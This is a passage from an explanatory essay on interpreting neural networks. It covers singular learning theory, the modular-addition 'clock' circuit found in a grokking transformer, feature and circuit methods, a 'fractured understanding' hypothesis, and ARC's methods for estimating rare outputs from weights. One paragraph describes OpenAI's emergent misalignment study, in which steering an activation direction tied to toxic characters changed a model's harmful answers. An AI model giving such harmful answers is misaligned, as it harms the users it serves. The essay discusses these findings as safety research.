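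The value of λ can also depend on tiny details of the loss. If we add 0.0001w² to a loss of w⁴, the extra term dominates once w is below 0.01, so the exact coefficient becomes 1/2 instead of 1/4. But at that point the loss is only about 10⁻⁸, and a learner would need about 100 million examples before the extra term affected its behaviour. With a million examples, it would still behave as if λ were 1/4, so the exact theorem gives the wrong answer for that amount of data.

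One of the post's examples is a network that approximates a large table of weights as the product of two smaller ones. The theory is simplest when the table has a few strong components and the rest are exactly zero. In real networks, the strength of the i-th component falls roughly as i^(−0.3) to i^(−0.5). With an exponent of −0.4, the tenth component is 0.40 times as strong as the first and the thousandth is 0.06 times as strong, so there is no clear point after which components count as zero. According to the post, the theory's prediction then fails even as a rough approximation.

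The post only sketches these calculations, and acknowledges that researchers using singular learning theory have made useful measurements. In small networks, for example, an estimate of λ tracked whether the network had memorised its data or learned a general procedure. Such measurements may be useful even if the formula that inspired them does not apply.

### A network that adds by rotating

The clearest example of reading a procedure from weights comes from a very small transformer. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add two numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after division by 113. Clocks work the same way with 12 in place of 113, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The team trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

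The network soon fitted every training pair but did badly on pairs it had not trained on. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns each number into an angle. On a clock face, nine is 270° and five is 150°. Together they make 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or two o'clock. The network does this in three steps:

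1. It converts a and b into the sines and cosines of the angles wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113 for a whole number k, the frequency.
2. It combines them using the school formula cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb), and a similar formula for the sine.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct remainder.

With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. For k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, and the right answer scores 1. The network uses five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores only 1.40, because the other four frequencies add just 0.40 to its score.

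Several tests support this account. The weights that produce the final scores are sums of sines and cosines at the five frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55%. Replacing the network's output scores with those from the formula reduced its already tiny loss. Removing the five frequencies made the network do no better than guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

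The procedure explains why the network succeeds on unseen pairs. Each number comes first in about 34 training pairs, which is enough for training to find its angle. The trigonometric formulas then hold for every pair, including those absent from the training data. We can also predict where the network would fail. If the team had left out every pair containing 57, training would not have given 57 the right angle, so the network should get sums with 57 wrong. A test on randomly chosen pairs would not have revealed that the network needs to see each number in training.

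The team could also tell in advance that the network would generalise. They measured its performance with only the five frequencies and with those frequencies removed. Both measurements changed steadily long before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The general procedure had formed gradually alongside the memorised answers, and the jump came when weight decay removed them. But the researchers could define these measurements only because they had already worked out the procedure from a fully trained network.

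Other researchers have extended the result to related tasks. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a network multiplies modulo a prime by adding angles. Multiplication had seemed to require a much messier procedure until the paper analysed it in terms of exponents. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3: 2 is 3², 6 is 3³ and 5 is 3⁵. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3⁵, which is 5. The network does something equivalent with angles. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric formulas in an image generator that had learned modular addition from pictures.

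A failure to find a simple procedure may therefore come from describing the network in the wrong terms. A procedure found in one network may also differ from the procedure in another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changes to the training settings produced different internal mechanisms. In simple fully connected networks, the number of frequencies used was about half the modulus, or about 56 for a modulus of 113, whereas transformers used far fewer.

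### How far this reaches in large models

Modular addition has a short mathematical description, and the team could check all 12,769 pairs. A chatbot's task has no such description and too many possible inputs to check. Researchers who study large models therefore usually look for features and circuits. Features are directions in the network's internal activity that correspond to something recognisable, and circuits are the connections through which some features affect others. One common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list.

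In OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, researchers strengthened or weakened a direction in the model's activations associated with toxic characters. This intervention is much better evidence than a correlation, because it shows that the direction affects the model's behaviour. It does not show that the direction is the only cause, or that harmful answers on an untested subject would also involve it.

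Simon and colleagues describe this field as still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement. It relies on the assumptions that features are directions, that each involves only some parts of the network, that few are active at once, and that complicated computations are built from simpler ones. Nobody has established when these assumptions hold. If an important feature is not a direction, for example, a search for directions could miss it.

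Researchers also tend to find what they know how to look for. Liu and colleagues could read the gravitational force from their orbit model because they already knew Newton's law. A medical network may use combinations of measurements that doctors have no name for, and those combinations could be the ones that fail at a new hospital.

The post *Returning to ARC*, by the executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives a test of how well we understand a model. Suppose we generate mathematics problems by a simple rule and ask how many GPT-5.6 will solve. We can run the model and count, but nobody can predict the number by analysing how the model works. Without an explanation of how it solves the problems, we also do not know which changes to them would make it fail.

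### The Fractured Understanding Hypothesis

Another possibility is that most networks contain no single procedure to find. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) addresses why people feel that a network must understand when it succeeds at hard tasks, but that it cannot when it fails at easy ones. He uses a modest definition, under which a system understands some property of its subject if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, has parts that correspond to the subject in a stable way, and supports reliable predictions. This kind of understanding comes in degrees and does not require consciousness or language.

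Freeborn argues that networks often meet this definition but fall short of scientific understanding in three ways. Their internal variables do not match the natural variables of the subject. They do not explicitly explain complicated things in terms of simpler ones. And their competence is spread over many fragments, each reliable in its own area, instead of following from a few general principles. He calls this the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis.

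Vafa's orbit model fits the description well, since the forces it predicted followed a different formula for each sample of solar systems. If a medical network is fractured in this way, good performance on one group of patients is weak evidence that it will perform well on another, even if the same biology applies to both.

The modular-addition network fits the hypothesis less well. Its variables are angles, which few people would think natural for addition, but a single procedure covers every pair of numbers. The procedure for multiplication looked disorderly until someone found the right terms for it, and some apparent fractures may also be orderly procedures that nobody has yet described in the right terms. A few examples cannot settle how common real fractures are in networks generally, which is what the hypothesis is about. Freeborn also leaves language models for separate treatment,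 because understanding language and understanding the world it describes are different achievements and need different evidence.

### Estimating rare outputs from the weights

ARC hopes to predict rare failures without people having to understand the network. It wants an algorithm that calculates how often a network will produce some output by analysing its weights, whereas importance sampling and extrapolation from near misses both require running the model many times.

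Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how to estimate how often small language models would give a particular token the highest score when the inputs came from a precisely defined distribution. One group of methods searched for inputs that produced the token and corrected for how unlikely those inputs were. Another fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolated from it. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and the search methods did better than extrapolation.

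Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested such methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest tokens, the search often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero. The best extrapolation method splits each recorded activity into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 10,000 inputs give 100 million combinations. This method wrongly assumes that the two parts are independent, and it tends to overestimate rare probabilities.

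Parulekar and Liu's method divides a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If one case in ten passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on for nine thresholds, the final probability is one in a billion, although no step involves an event rarer than one in ten. After each threshold, the algorithm discards the cases that failed, copies the others and changes the copies slightly. The cases are patterns of internal activity instead of text, and they come from a distribution fitted to real activity, so any error in that distribution affects the estimate.

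The newer method did better than the older one for one and four layers, and about equally well for two, when overestimates and underestimates carried about the same penalty. When underestimates carried a much heavier penalty, the older method could do better because it usually erred by overestimating. A regulator looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer the older method.

In 2026 ARC turned to a simpler problem that needs no sampled activity. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies fully connected networks with random weights and inputs that follow a bell curve. In the pump network, for example, if temperature and vibration are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output of each ReLU unit is 1/√(2π), or 0.399, so the network's average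 output is 2 × 0.399 − 1 = −0.20. To estimate this by sampling with a typical error of 0.01, we would have to run the network on about 6,800 pumps.

In a larger network, the algorithm calculates statistics for the activity in each layer from those of the layer before. These include each unit's average activity and how pairs of units vary together. They can also include higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. These departures are small in a wide random network because each unit adds up many small, almost unrelated contributions. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers, their best method beats sampling once the network is wide enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU.

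With the same number of arithmetic operations as sampling, the method had about 1,000 times lower squared error on networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, and 10 to 100 times lower on networks with four. With eight layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling. The programs also often ran more slowly than expected from these operation counts.

The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. In these tests, a function that returns 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise replaced the last ReLU, so the average output was a small probability. Using about as much computation as running 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%. That many samples would almost always contain no such event.

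None of this yet works for trained networks. Training can create relations among many units that can't be detected by examining only a few of them. Suppose nine units behave like independent coin flips, and a tenth is on exactly when an even number of the nine are on. Any nine of the ten look independent, so an algorithm that tracks relations among at most nine units would treat all ten as independent coin flips. It would estimate the probability of all ten being on as about one in 1,000, when it is actually zero. Tracking every relation among ten units in a layer of 256 would take about 10²⁴ numbers.

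The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the random network to the first step of a proof by induction. The next step would be to update the description of the network after each step of training, using extra information about which relations have become important. ARC has not yet found a way to do this. It did use its estimates to successfully train a small network to imitate another, but the training was slightly less efficient than ordinary gradient descent, possibly because the estimates became less reliable as the weights stopped being random.

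ARC conjectures that, given information about how a network was trained, one can estimate anything about it at least as well by analysing it as by running it. If so, one could predict, without playing any games, how often one chess network would beat another. *Returning to ARC* argues that physicists and mathematicians have eventually explained almost every surprising regularity they found. It is less confident that a computer could find such explanations for large networks with a reasonable amount of computation, and puts the chance of ARC achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

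If the method did work, developers could calculate how a network would behave on inputs from a new source without collecting any. They would need an exact definition of the output they fear and an exact description of the new source, which nobody has for hospital patients or users' questions. They would also need the right answers. For the hospital that had treated only adults, developers could calculate how often its network would diagnose influenza in children, but not how many of those children have it.
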